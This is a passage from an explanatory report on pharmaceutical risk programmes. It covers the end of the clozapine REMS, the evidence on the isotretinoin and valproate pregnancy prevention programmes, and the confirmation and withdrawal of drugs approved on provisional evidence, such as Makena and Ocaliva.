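Clozapine is the only drug FDA has approved for schizophrenia that persists despite other treatment. In the trial that led to its approval, 30% of such patients responded to clozapine within six weeks, compared with 4% on another antipsychotic. A later trial enrolled 956 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder who were at high risk of suicide. Over two years, 24% of those taking clozapine attempted suicide or needed hospital care because of an imminent risk of suicide, compared with 32% on olanzapine.

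That is 80 fewer patients per 1,000, while about four per 1,000 would develop severe neutropenia in the first year at the rate in the veterans study. The two outcomes are not equally serious, and clozapine has other dangers, including seizures, heart inflammation and bowel obstruction. But for patients like these, a restriction that keeps many of them from the drug could easily do more harm than it prevents. Interrupting treatment is also dangerous, because stopping clozapine suddenly can quickly bring on a psychotic episode.

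FDA estimates that 814,000 to 1.2 million Americans have schizophrenia that resists other treatment. Just under 148,000 people received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023. Among Medicaid patients who met the criteria for treatment resistance, doctors started clozapine in only 5.5% of treatment episodes.

Nobody has established how much of this gap the REMS caused. FDA's briefing originally said that full enforcement could have delayed or denied treatment to more than 45,000 patients a year. FDA (2024) withdrew this figure in its list of corrections and reported instead that exceptions to the rules had given 64,208 patients access to clozapine. That number covers about two and a half years and does not measure how many patients would otherwise have missed doses or become ill.

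Despite these problems, most doctors in one survey supported the programme's testing requirements. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital, working with FDA, surveyed doctors who had prescribed clozapine in 2021 or 2022, and 196 replied. Of these, 60% reported frequent delays because of the required blood tests, but about two-thirds thought the advantages of the requirements outweighed the disadvantages. The survey left out doctors who had avoided clozapine, some of whom may have done so because of the programme.

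### The vote and the end of the programme

On 19 November 2024, FDA asked its advisers whether two parts of the clozapine REMS were necessary for safe use: reporting and checking blood counts, and training doctors and pharmacists. They voted 14 to 1 against each. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) give their reasons. Most members trusted doctors to continue testing, as they do with some cancer drugs that have no REMS. Others expected some tests to be missed but considered this acceptable in exchange for better access. Some thought that the focus on neutropenia distracted prescribers from the drug's other risks.

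One of the two dissenters proposed keeping a simpler system for the first 18 weeks of treatment, when neutropenia is most likely. This would have removed the burden from long-term patients. The other dissenter favoured keeping only the training. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, wanted support for testing without "a punitive and technocratic approach".

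According to FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025), from 24 February 2025 the agency no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine REMS, and it instructed the manufacturers to apply for the programme's removal. The REMS formally ended on 13 June. The label still carries a boxed warning and recommends the same schedule of tests, but pharmacists no longer have to check the results. Later in June, FDA ended the programmes for CAR-T therapies, cancer treatments made from a patient's own immune cells, because hospitals had gained experience managing their side effects.

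In its announcement about clozapine that August, FDA (2025) said it expected access to improve, but gave no results. The years without enforcement give a rough idea of what to expect. About 142,000 people received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2016, 130,000 in 2020 and 147,000 in 2023, two years after FDA suspended the checks. The increase since 2020 may partly reflect recovery from the pandemic. A larger rise would have been likely if the checks had been the main obstacle, although many clinics continued to follow the rules. Patients still need frequent blood tests, and many doctors remain wary of the drug's other side effects.

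Testing declined slightly over the same years, but the decline began before FDA suspended the checks, and the pandemic also disrupted routine care. FDA could repeat the Sentinel analysis for patients who started clozapine after the programme ended. A further drop in testing would matter most in the first 18 weeks of treatment.

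## Whether pregnancy prevention programmes for isotretinoin and valproate work

Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, and valproate, a treatment mainly for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, can cause serious birth defects if taken during pregnancy. Regulators allow their sale under pregnancy prevention programmes, which combine warnings, contraception and pregnancy tests. The US programme for isotretinoin, iPLEDGE, is a REMS with elements to assure safe use. The European programme for valproate is one of the additional safety measures that EU risk management plans can contain. Both programmes should be easier to judge than the clozapine programme, because a pregnancy usually leaves a medical record. But estimates of how many American women become pregnant while taking isotretinoin differ about fivefold.

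### How to evaluate a programme

Researchers can measure whether people follow a programme's steps, for example by counting signed forms and pregnancy tests, or they can measure outcomes, meaning pregnancies exposed to the drug and affected children. Data on whether people follow the steps are easier to collect, but they can improve without any benefit. Before iPLEDGE, the health plan Kaiser Permanente began requiring a negative pregnancy test before its pharmacies dispensed isotretinoin. According to *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (2011), testing increased, but the rate of fetal exposure was 0.21% before the change and 0.23% after it. The most common reason for an exposure was that the woman had not used two methods of contraception, which a pregnancy test does not change.

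A simple before-and-after comparison can also credit a programme with a change that was already under way. An interrupted time series avoids this by using monthly data to estimate the earlier trend. Hughes, Buckley and colleagues (2022), in *Valproate utilisation trends among women of childbearing potential in Ireland*, applied the method to national pharmacy claims around two EU measures, of December 2014 and April 2018. For a single measure that starts in month t₀, the basic model is

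ln(rate in month t) = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − t₀)

D is 0 before the measure and 1 afterwards. The earlier trend is b, the sudden change is c, and the change in trend is d. If prescribing was already falling by 1% a month and continues to fall at that pace, c and d will be close to zero, even if prescribing ends up much lower. The method cannot separate the measure from anything else that happened at the same time, such as news reports about affected children. A comparison group that the measure does not cover can help.

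Researchers also have to choose a denominator. Suppose 10,000 women take a drug and 20 of them have an exposed pregnancy in a year. If a programme halves the number of users, and 10 of the remaining 5,000 have an exposed pregnancy the next year, fewer children are at risk. But the annual rate among users is still 2 in 1,000, so the programme has not made the drug's use any safer.

### From warning letters to iPLEDGE

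When FDA approved isotretinoin in 1982, it relied on the label and letters to doctors. The manufacturer added a programme of education, consent forms and reminders in 1988. By 2000, an assessment had found that 36% of women of childbearing age had no pregnancy test before treatment, according to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing for the agency's advisers.

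Under the next programme, SMART, doctors were meant to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to certify that they had tested the patient for pregnancy and counselled her. Well over 90% of prescriptions had the sticker, but about 9% of the women who reported receiving a prescription with a sticker said they had not had a pregnancy test.

iPLEDGE replaced the stickers with a central database and took full effect on 1 March 2006. It is FDA's largest REMS, with more than 300,000 new patients a year. Until FDA's recent changes, a woman who could become pregnant had to go through these steps:

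1. Her doctor enrolled her, explained the risks and obtained a negative pregnancy test.
2. She used two forms of contraception, or committed to abstinence, for at least 30 days.
3. A certified laboratory did a second test at least 19 days after the first.
4. The doctor entered the result and her contraception in the database, and confirmed the counselling.
5. She entered her contraception separately and answered questions about the risks. Her main method had to match the doctor's entry.
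6. The pharmacist obtained an authorisation number and supplied no more than 30 days of capsules, within seven days of the test.

She and her doctor repeated the laboratory test and the database entries every month. She also needed a test at the end of treatment and another a month later. Men had to enrol too, partly because a pharmacist cannot tell from a name whether a patient could become pregnant.

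### Pregnancy rates before and after 2006

The most direct comparison comes from Kaiser Permanente in California. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (2011) followed 8,344 women who took isotretinoin in the two years before or the two years after iPLEDGE began, and confirmed exposures from their medical charts. The rate fell from 3.11 to 2.67 fetal exposures per 1,000 courses of treatment, a difference that could easily be chance. The hazard ratio was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.61), so the data are consistent with anything from a 64% reduction in risk to a 61% increase.

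The study was too small to settle the question. It needed about 15,000 courses under each programme to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the risk, but it had only 9,912 in total. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* wrongly describes the reduction as significant.

The table compares this study with other estimates. The figures for the first two programmes come from two Boston University surveys that patients volunteered for, the *Survey of Accutane Use in Women* and the *Survey of Isotretinoin Use in Women*. The adverse event and foreign figures come from a German study, *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*.

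| Setting | How researchers counted | Exposed pregnancies |
|---|---|---|
| US, programme of 1988 | Survey of volunteers | 2.5 per 1,000 courses |
| US, SMART | Survey of volunteers | 1.9 per 1,000 courses |
| Kaiser, SMART | Medical charts | 3.1 per 1,000 courses |
| Kaiser, iPLEDGE, 2006 to 2008 | Medical charts | 2.7 per 1,000 courses |
| US, iPLEDGE, 2017 to 2021 | Programme's pregnancy registry | 0.6 to 0.9 per 1,000 women treated |
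| US, 1997 to 2017 | Adverse event reports | 3.3 to 6.5 per 1,000 users |
| Canada, 1996 to 2011 | Health records | 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 users |
| Germany | Health records | 3.5 to 6.7 per 1,000 users |
| France, 1987 to 2011 | Several studies combined | 0.3 to 1.0 per 1,000 users |

FDA used the registry's low and stable pregnancy rate as evidence that iPLEDGE was meeting its goal of preventing fetal exposure. But the registry probably does not include every pregnancy. It had recorded 2,720 by December 2021, while *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* cites more than 4,600 reported between 2006 and 2017 alone. Adverse event reports can include duplicates, so the true number may lie between the two figures.

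The reported pregnancy rate peaked at 0.65% in iPLEDGE's first year, then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%. The peak may partly reflect better reporting, since the new programme was designed to record every pregnancy. The dermatologist Arielle Nagler, quoted in MDedge's *iPledge*, argued that the later decline could be due to long-acting contraceptives, better education about contraception, or doctors growing tired of filing reports.

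The manufacturers make a stronger claim for the programme. IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), from the group of companies that run iPLEDGE, contrasts the programme's pregnancy rate with 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 American women a year. A course of isotretinoin lasts up to 20 weeks, so the equivalent for one course is about 17 per 1,000, still far above any estimate in the table. But the programme may not explain the whole difference, because many patients are teenagers who are not sexually active, and women who know that a drug causes birth defects would probably take care to avoid pregnancy without a database.

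IPMG also cites a Canadian study as finding 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 women during treatment, but *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* gives 3.1 to 6.2 for the same study, and 24.9 only when follow-up was extended by up to 42 weeks. Canada's programme is voluntary and nobody checks compliance, so IPMG's figures would be good evidence for the American approach. The lower figures, however, are about the same as those from American adverse event reports.

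The clearest benefit is that, over 16 years, iPLEDGE detected at least 516 pregnancies before the first dose. All these women had tested negative at enrolment and positive after the 30-day wait. Many would otherwise have started the drug while pregnant, although a second test could have detected these pregnancies without the rest of the programme.

### Pregnancies that begin during treatment

In five reporting periods from March 2017 to December 2021, the registry recorded 926 pregnancies that were or may have been exposed to isotretinoin. About 66% of the women conceived while taking the drug, 7% before they started and 8% in the month after they stopped; the timing was unknown for the rest. Monthly pregnancy tests limit how long an exposure lasts, and the median exposure was 16 to 17 days, but even a short exposure can cause severe birth defects.

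The programme depends on contraception to prevent these pregnancies, but it can only record contraceptive use, not enforce it. Pharmacies almost always complied with the authorisation rule, dispensing no more than 2 in 10,000 prescriptions without authorisation. Yet prescribers attributed 23% to 36% of the pregnancies to a failure to use two methods of contraception, and another 8% to 28% to contraceptive failure. Patients most often chose abstinence, or birth control pills with condoms. Implants and intrauterine devices fail in fewer than 1% of users a year because users do not have to remember anything.

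There is little evidence that iPLEDGE changed women's use of contraception. The same review that misreported the Kaiser result also summarises a study of prescription claims from 2004 to 2008, which found a small increase in contraceptive use among isotretinoin patients when the programme began, but no lasting change. Prescriptions for isotretinoin also fell, which could have reduced the number of exposed pregnancies without making treatment safer.

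The programme also loses its main means of enforcement when treatment ends, because it enforces monthly tests by withholding the next capsules from women who skip one. In the 2021 reporting period, about 80% of patients who completed treatment did not complete the tests due afterwards.

### The 2021 platform failure and later changes

In December 2021, iPLEDGE moved to a new database because the company that ran the old one had withdrawn. The move failed in a similar way to the clozapine programme's change of administrator only weeks earlier. Records did not transfer properly, many doctors and patients could not log in, and the call centre could not handle the volume of calls. A month later, FDA was still working with the manufacturers to restore access. It had proposed two temporary solutions, but the companies said they could not introduce them quickly, according to FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk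 Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*.

Many patients had their treatment interrupted. Pharmacies dispensed about 2.01 million isotretinoin prescriptions in 2022, down from 2.07 million in 2021. This was the first annual fall since at least 2013, and the failure may have contributed to it. The effect on pregnancies is unclear, because the figures the FDA gave its advisers end three days before the new system opened.

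The failure led FDA to review the whole programme. Under one of the most unpopular rules, the 19-day lockout, a woman who did not collect her first prescription within seven days of her pregnancy test had to wait at least 19 days from that test before taking another. The rule had delayed about 173,000 courses of treatment since March 2017 and detected 12 pregnancies, or one for every 14,400 delays.

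MDedge's *Frustration over iPLEDGE evident at FDA meeting* reports that most of FDA's advisers voted in March 2023 to change the lockout and the monthly record of counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant. FDA ordered the changes that November and approved them on 9 February 2026, to take effect 180 days later. Under the new rules, women can repeat a missed pregnancy test immediately. Doctors may accept home tests during and after treatment, but tests before the first dose must take place in a medical setting. For patients who cannot become pregnant, doctors have to record counselling only once, at enrolment.

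Home pregnancy tests are more convenient but easier to fake. FDA allowed them during the pandemic, and at one institution 14 of the 89 patients who used them then falsified a result, for example by sending a stock photograph from the internet. The number of reported pregnancies stayed about the same during the pandemic, but this is only mildly reassuring because FDA does not know how many women used home tests.

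FDA also told the manufacturers to stop tracking the outcome of each pregnancy in the registry. At least a third of the women were lost to follow-up, and the harm to the fetus was already well established. The change makes sense for reducing paperwork, but the registry will no longer show how many affected children are born.

### Valproate and the programme of 2018

Valproate causes birth defects in about 1 in 9 babies exposed in pregnancy and developmental problems in up to 4 in 10, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. A woman can finish a course of isotretinoin before she tries to become pregnant, but valproate is usually a long-term treatment, and stopping it may bring back her seizures.

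The EU strengthened its warnings about valproate in October 2014. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee reviewed them in 2018 and found that many patients were still not well informed (*Secular Trends in the Use of Valproate‐Containing Medicines in Women*). The 2018 rules ban valproate in pregnancy for bipolar disorder and migraine, and for epilepsy unless no other treatment works (*The Awareness and Adherence of the Valproate Pregnancy Prevention Program*). Women who could become pregnant may take it only if other treatments fail and they follow a pregnancy prevention programme. In the UK, the specialist and the patient must review the risks every year and complete a form (*Valproate medicines and serious harms in pregnancy*, from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA).

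Valproate prescribing to women and girls in England has fallen by about half since then. NHS England's *Medicines and Pregnancy Registry* shows that the number under 55 receiving it fell from 27,450 in April 2018 to 13,910 in September 2025. The registry links prescriptions to maternity and hospital records, so it does not depend on doctors to report pregnancies. MHRA's *Valproate prescribing CPRD report January 2018 June 2024* found a slightly steeper fall of 56% among those aged 16 to 44, the ages when pregnancy is most likely, and a 77% fall in new prescriptions.

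Exposed pregnancies have become rarer too. Between April 2018 and September 2025, 366 women in England received valproate in a month when they were pregnant, an average of about 24 every six months. From October 2024 to March 2025 there were five, and another 75 women stopped the drug before becoming pregnant (The Pharmaceutical Journal). The fall in the number of users is too small to explain the whole drop. However, almost half of the remaining users are aged 45 to 54, so the average user is less likely to become pregnant. The most recent count may also rise as more maternity records arrive.

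It is hard to say how much of the change the 2018 programme caused. Men offer a rough comparison, because the programme did not cover them. New prescriptions for men aged 16 to 44 fell by 78% between 2018 and 2024, including a 63% drop after the MHRA announced restrictions for men in November 2023, according to Epilepsy Action's *MHRA report shows falling sodium valproate prescriptions*. If the 63% is measured from the level just before the announcement, new prescriptions for men had already fallen by about 40% by then. Doctors may have been moving away from valproate for other reasons, or the warnings about women may have made them more cautious with men. But prescribing among all male patients fell by only 14%, which suggests that the rules did affect women already taking the drug.

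Results from other countries are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate* used health records from France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK to compare pregnancies before and after EU safety measures took effect.

| | Exposed pregnancies before | Exposed pregnancies after |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries | 451 of 923 (48.9%) | 182 of 350 (52.0%) |
| Sweden | 179 of 402 (44.5%) | 77 of 140 (55.0%) |
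| UK | 214 of 435 (49.2%) | 85 of 177 (48.0%) |

The share of pregnancies exposed to valproate stayed about the same, but the number of exposed pregnancies per woman-year of follow-up fell because women in the study were having fewer pregnancies. This was possibly because more of them used contraception or because the group had changed. A regulator could call the measures a success or a failure depending on which result it chose.

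Exposure also continues outside the main populations of these five databases. In Catalonia, *Women's health in focus* identified at least 302 exposed pregnancies among 99,605, or about 1 in 330. Prescribing fell during pregnancy and rose again afterwards.

### Two specialists, and precautions for men

By 2022, the MHRA was concerned that doctors were not following the programme consistently and that pregnancies were still being exposed to valproate. Its *Valproate report review and expert advice* also cites new evidence of risks for male patients. On the advice of the independent Commission on Human Medicines, the agency introduced a stricter rule in January 2024. No patient under 55, male or female, may start valproate unless two specialists independently agree that no other treatment is effective or tolerated, or that the reproductive risks do not apply. Women already taking it need a second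 specialist's signature at their next annual review, according to Numark's guide for pharmacists, *Regulatory Requirements for Valproates*.

Early results suggest that the rule reduced prescribing. A study of 4.8 million prescriptions from about 8,000 general practices, covering January 2022 to April 2025, found that the number of people on valproate was rising by about 13 a month before the rule and falling by 72 a month afterwards (Pulse). This reversal is better evidence than a continuing decline would be, because the earlier trend cannot explain it. But the study measured only prescribing, and requiring a second signature could also keep the drug from people who need it.

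The evidence for restricting men's treatment is much weaker. A study of health registers in Denmark, Norway and Sweden suggested that children might have a higher risk of developmental disorders if their fathers took valproate around conception. The EU introduced precautions in 2024, and that September the MHRA advised men on valproate and their partners to use contraception. In February 2025, the MHRA decided that men already taking the drug did not need a review by a second specialist (MHRA's *Valproate*).

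A later study using only Danish registers found no increased risk, which prompted the EU to look again. In June 2026, EMA concluded that the evidence was inconsistent and that it could not tell whether any increased risk came from valproate or from the fathers' illnesses, according to Swissinfo's *La EMA mantiene precauciones con valproato en hombres*. It kept the precautions until results are available from a larger study it has required from the manufacturers, in 2028 at the earliest. France also requires men to show the pharmacist a form signed by both patient and doctor, according to Vidal's *Hommes traités par valproate avant la conception*.

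### What patients may lose without valproate

Critics of the restrictions argue that they cause some patients to lose control of their seizures, and sometimes to die. Valproate is one of the most effective drugs for generalised epilepsies, in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start. Seizures can cause fatal accidents, and frequent convulsions raise the risk of sudden death. A woman whose seizures return may also lose her driving licence or her job, and seizures in pregnancy can endanger the fetus.

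The prescribing data offer only indirect evidence on this. Epilepsy Action reports that 29% of women and girls aged 16 to 44 who took valproate for epilepsy before May 2018 switched to lamotrigine or levetiracetam and did not switch back. Some probably did well on the new drug, but others may have stayed on it despite having more seizures because they feared that valproate would harm a future pregnancy. In Catalonia, eight women started valproate as they entered the last third of pregnancy. The researchers suggest that alternatives may have failed or seizures worsened. This is consistent with the critics' argument, but it involves very few women.

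The objection is serious because the restrictions affect many more people than would ever have an exposed pregnancy. Of the 55,757 women and girls who received valproate in England since April 2018, 1,797, or about 3%, had a pregnancy. The recent figure of five exposed pregnancies in six months is about 19 below the average of 24. At the usual risks, that would mean about two fewer babies with birth defects and up to eight fewer children with developmental problems every six months. About 13,500 fewer women and girls take the drug. If 1 in 100 of them had worse seizures as a result, that would be 135 people.

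The restrictions may still do more good than harm, because the number of children spared grows every year, the disabilities they avoid can last a lifetime, and many patients have a good alternative. But this comparison is a strong reason to make exceptions for women who cannot or do not intend to become pregnant, and to count seizures and deaths alongside exposed pregnancies. The case for a restriction that worsens seizure control is even weaker for men, whose treatment may pose no risk to their children.

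The MHRA has already relaxed a similar rule for isotretinoin. From 2023, it required a second prescriber to approve the drug for patients under 18. It has since replaced that requirement with a revised risk form and a national audit, and kept the pregnancy prevention programme (MHRA, 2026).

### Thalidomide and the features that matter

Thalidomide, which caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies around 1960, is the best-known precedent for these programmes. FDA first approved the drug in 1998 and made registration, contraception and pregnancy tests compulsory. It later applied similar rules to the related drug lenalidomide. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* points out that doctors prescribe thalidomide much less widely than isotretinoin.

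The patients are also different, because doctors prescribe thalidomide and lenalidomide mainly for multiple myeloma, a cancer that mostly affects older people. Few of these patients could become pregnant, so the number of exposed pregnancies would probably be low even with a mediocre programme. If 1,000 women who could become pregnant took one of these drugs and none had an exposed pregnancy, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 3 per 1,000, which is roughly the rate among Kaiser's isotretinoin patients before iPLEDGE. Strict control may also be more practical when a few thousand cancer specialists prescribe a drug than when 20,000 doctors prescribe one for acne.

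The isotretinoin record suggests that a pregnancy test before the first dose is worth keeping because it finds women who are already pregnant. There is much less evidence that the monthly questions, matching database entries and waiting periods add to that benefit. Better contraception could prevent more exposures, since most exposed pregnancies begin during treatment, but no study described here compared a programme that promoted implants or intrauterine devices with one that did not. With valproate, the largest changes came from having fewer people take it. This prevents exposures regardless of how well patients use contraception, but it is also the approach most likely to harm patients who need the drug.

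Poor data limit even well-designed studies. The EU also revised its programme for isotretinoin and related drugs in 2018. *Impact of the 2018 revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme* examined the results in Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, but could not analyse pregnancy testing because most of the databases did not record it. In one Spanish database, only about 5% of prescriptions followed a recorded test, both before and after the revision. The rate at which pregnant women received these drugs fell in every database, but the fall was statistically significant in only two.

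After FDA's changes to iPLEDGE, researchers could compare women who test at home with those who test in a clinic, and see whether exposures increase now that the lockout is gone. They would need to know where each test took place, which the iPLEDGE system did not record when FDA allowed home tests during the pandemic.

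## Approval on provisional evidence and its withdrawal

Isotretinoin and valproate both work, and the debate is about how to use them safely. Regulators approve some other medicines before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer or feel better, and rely on a later trial to find out. If the trial doesn't show a benefit, the regulator is supposed to withdraw the approval.

### How accelerated approval works

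FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. It is for drugs that treat serious conditions, and it has four steps:

1. The company shows in a trial that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In cancer, this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink (the response rate) or the time until the disease gets worse (progression-free survival).
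2. FDA approves the drug if it considers the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company can then sell it.
3. The company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit.
4. If the trial confirms the benefit, FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, FDA can withdraw the approval.

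FDA accepts some surrogates even for regular approval. Lowering LDL cholesterol, for example, reliably lowers the risk of heart attacks. Accelerated approval allows surrogates with much weaker support. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review for an institute that assesses the value of drugs, describes how far FDA stretched the standard for eteplirsen (Exondys 51), a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which the muscles lack a protein called dystrophin. People with a milder form of the disease typically have 10% to 50% of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be likely to help. Patients in the eteplirsen trials reached less than 1%, but FDA approved the drug in 2016.

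A surrogate also predicts only a drug's benefit, not its harms. Bevacizumab (Avastin) delayed the growth of advanced breast cancer in the trial that led to its accelerated approval in 2008, but four later trials did not confirm a benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the drug's failure to extend survival partly to deaths caused by the treatment.

### Conditional authorisation in the EU

The EU has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. According to *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation*, a medicine must meet four conditions to qualify. Its benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, the company must be likely to supply full data later, the medicine must fill an unmet medical need, and the benefit of having it immediately must outweigh the risk of approving it while data are still missing.

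The regulator sets specific obligations that require the company to supply the missing data by a deadline, and these appear as category 2 studies in the risk management plan. The conditional authorisation lasts one year, and EMA reviews it annually until the company has met the obligations and can receive a standard authorisation. It ends if nobody renews it, unlike a US accelerated approval, which continues until somebody ends it. By the end of 2023, the EU had granted 89 conditional authorisations, almost half of them in the previous four years (*Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*).

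### How often the later trial confirms a benefit

Of the 278 accelerated approvals FDA granted up to 2021, it had converted half to regular approval, after a median of 3.2 years. The most detailed evidence concerns cancer drugs, which make up most of the total. Researchers count approved uses instead of drugs, because FDA can approve one drug for several cancers. The table compares two groups, the first from a JAMA study as summarised by Advisory Board (2024), a healthcare research firm, and the second from *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025).

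| | 46 cancer uses approved 2013 to 2017 | 90 cancer uses approved 2012 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 63% | 57% |
| Withdrawn | 22% | 18% |
| Still unresolved | 15% | 26% |
| Trials showed a benefit to patients | 43% (longer survival or better quality of life) | 30% (longer survival) |
| Trials showed no such benefit | 41% | 33% |

Conversion to full approval does not reliably show that a drug helps patients. In the first group, FDA converted 29 uses but only 20 had a proven effect on survival or quality of life, so at least nine were converted without one. In the second, 25 of the 51 converted uses had evidence of longer survival. FDA converted the other 26 on surrogate measures, the same kind of evidence that had justified their provisional approval.

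Some of these drugs may work better than the trials suggest. When patients in the comparison group get worse, many trials let them switch to the new drug, which narrows the difference in survival between the groups. A trial may also be too small to detect a modest gain. But in either case, doctors have to prescribe the drug without knowing whether it prolongs life, often years after an approval that was meant to be temporary.

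Many confirmatory trials also run late. In 2022, the HHS Inspector General found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished trials, of which 35 had passed their original completion date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a compilation by a vendor to the drug industry. More recently, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the US were overdue. The earlier comparison of late obligations for cancer drugs suggested that punctuality is no better in the EU.

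A deadline can also be so distant that meeting it achieves little. FDA gave accelerated approval to two drugs for a rare lymphoma, pralatrexate (Folotyn) and belinostat (Beleodaq). As of 2023, according to BioWorld, the final report of their confirmatory trial was due in 2030, more than 20 years after pralatrexate was approved and 16 years after belinostat was.

### How long the provisional period lasts

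FDA appears to be deciding faster whether cancer drugs approved on provisional evidence should keep their approval. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* compares approvals from 1992 to 2013 with those from 2014 to 2024. The median time to full approval fell from 4.3 years to 2.3, and the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2.

These figures exaggerate the improvement because the recent group contains only quick decisions. If FDA takes ten years to withdraw a drug approved in 2020, for example, that withdrawal cannot appear in the data yet. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report by the cancer research society AACR, found that the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6 among the 46 uses in the table, all of which had at least five years of follow-up. The time to withdrawal still fell in that group, from 9.9 years to 3.6. FDA has also become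 much more willing to withdraw approvals, removing six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then.

The drugs that help most tend to leave the provisional stage first, partly because trials detect large effects sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that FDA converted uses with a proven survival benefit after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for other uses. As a result, patients take provisional drugs for longer when the drugs turn out not to prolong life. In breast cancer, Naci and colleagues found an average provisional period of 16 months for uses with a survival benefit and 36 months for those without.

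### Makena, from approval to removal

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. FDA granted it accelerated approval on 3 February 2011 based on an intermediate clinical endpoint, an early effect on patients that FDA thought likely to predict a more important one. The confirmatory trial was to test whether the babies were healthier.

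The trial result came in 2019, eight years later. Makena did not reduce deaths or serious illness among newborns, and the trial did not show that it prevented preterm birth. BioPharma Dive describes the long argument that followed over whether some groups of women might still benefit. This is hard to settle because if researchers test enough groups, one will probably look better by chance. Makena was also the only available treatment to prevent preterm birth, so doctors who stopped using it had no alternative to offer.

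In 2020, FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal. The manufacturer, later called Covis, did not agree to remove the drug and was entitled to a hearing, which took place in October 2022. An official from another part of FDA presided, and the drug centre and the company argued their cases before outside experts, who voted 14 to 1 for removal. The following January, the presiding official sent her recommendations to the FDA commissioner and chief scientist in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023).

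Covis then offered to withdraw the drug gradually, so that pregnant women could finish their treatment and the company could use up its stock. FDA refused, RAPS reports, because it had concluded that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. Makena could cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions. On 6 April 2023, FDA withdrew approval of Makena and its generic copies with immediate effect. In its decision, FDA quoted one of the experts, the obstetrician Anjali Kaimal: "Faced with that powerless feeling, is false hope really any hope at all?" Kaimal wanted another trial but did not think women should take the drug in the meantime (NPR (2023)).

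Fortune (2023) called this the first time FDA had forced the removal of a drug it had approved on early data. In 2011, FDA withdrew its approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer over the maker's objections, but the drug remained on sale for other cancers.

Women could therefore receive Makena for about eight years before the trial result and almost four years after it. The public dispute lasted 30 months from FDA's proposal to its final decision, less than a third as long as the wait for the trial. A faster hearing would have spared the women treated after 2020, but only a faster trial could have spared those treated earlier.

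### Ocaliva in two jurisdictions

Obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) treats primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease that gradually destroys the bile ducts in the liver. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2016, and the EU gave it a conditional authorisation. The confirmatory evidence was disappointing in both cases, but the two regulators responded differently.

In June 2024, EMA (2024) concluded that Ocaliva's benefits no longer outweighed its risks and recommended revoking its authorisation. The European Commission, which takes the final decision, revoked it on 30 August. Five days later, the president of the EU's General Court suspended the Commission's decision at the request of Advanz Pharma, which sold the drug in Europe. Advanz announced that Ocaliva was again available to new and existing patients (pharmaphorum's *Advanz wins stay on EU revocation of Ocaliva license*). In November,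 the court declined to extend the suspension, and the revocation took effect (The Pharma Letter's *Ocaliva officially pulled off European market* (2024)). Advanz said it would keep supplying individual patients through special access schemes.

The drug failed to reduce deaths, liver transplants and other serious outcomes in the confirmatory trial. A comparison with medical records of untreated patients favoured the drug, which gave the company an argument for keeping it, although confounding could explain the result. In the United States, FDA's advisers voted that the data did not support full approval, and FDA refused to grant it. FDA still let the company sell the drug while it considered more data, even though some patients had suffered serious liver injuries.

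In 2025, FDA identified further safety concerns, stopped clinical trials of the drug and asked its manufacturer, Intercept, to withdraw it. Intercept agreed. IntuitionLabs dates the withdrawal to 24 November 2025, about a year after the drug lost its authorisation in the EU.

Both regulators had found the confirmatory evidence inadequate, and they differed mainly over who should get the drug while doubts remained. The EU's yearly renewal did not make removal automatic. EMA carried out a special review, the Commission had to issue a decision, and a court could put the drug back on sale while the company challenged that decision.

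### The US reform of 2022

In late 2022, Congress gave FDA more power over accelerated approval through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). Some companies had not enrolled a single patient or finalised a trial protocol more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, a law firm's summary. The Act made four main changes:

- FDA may require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards.
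- It may attach conditions to the trial, such as enrolment targets.
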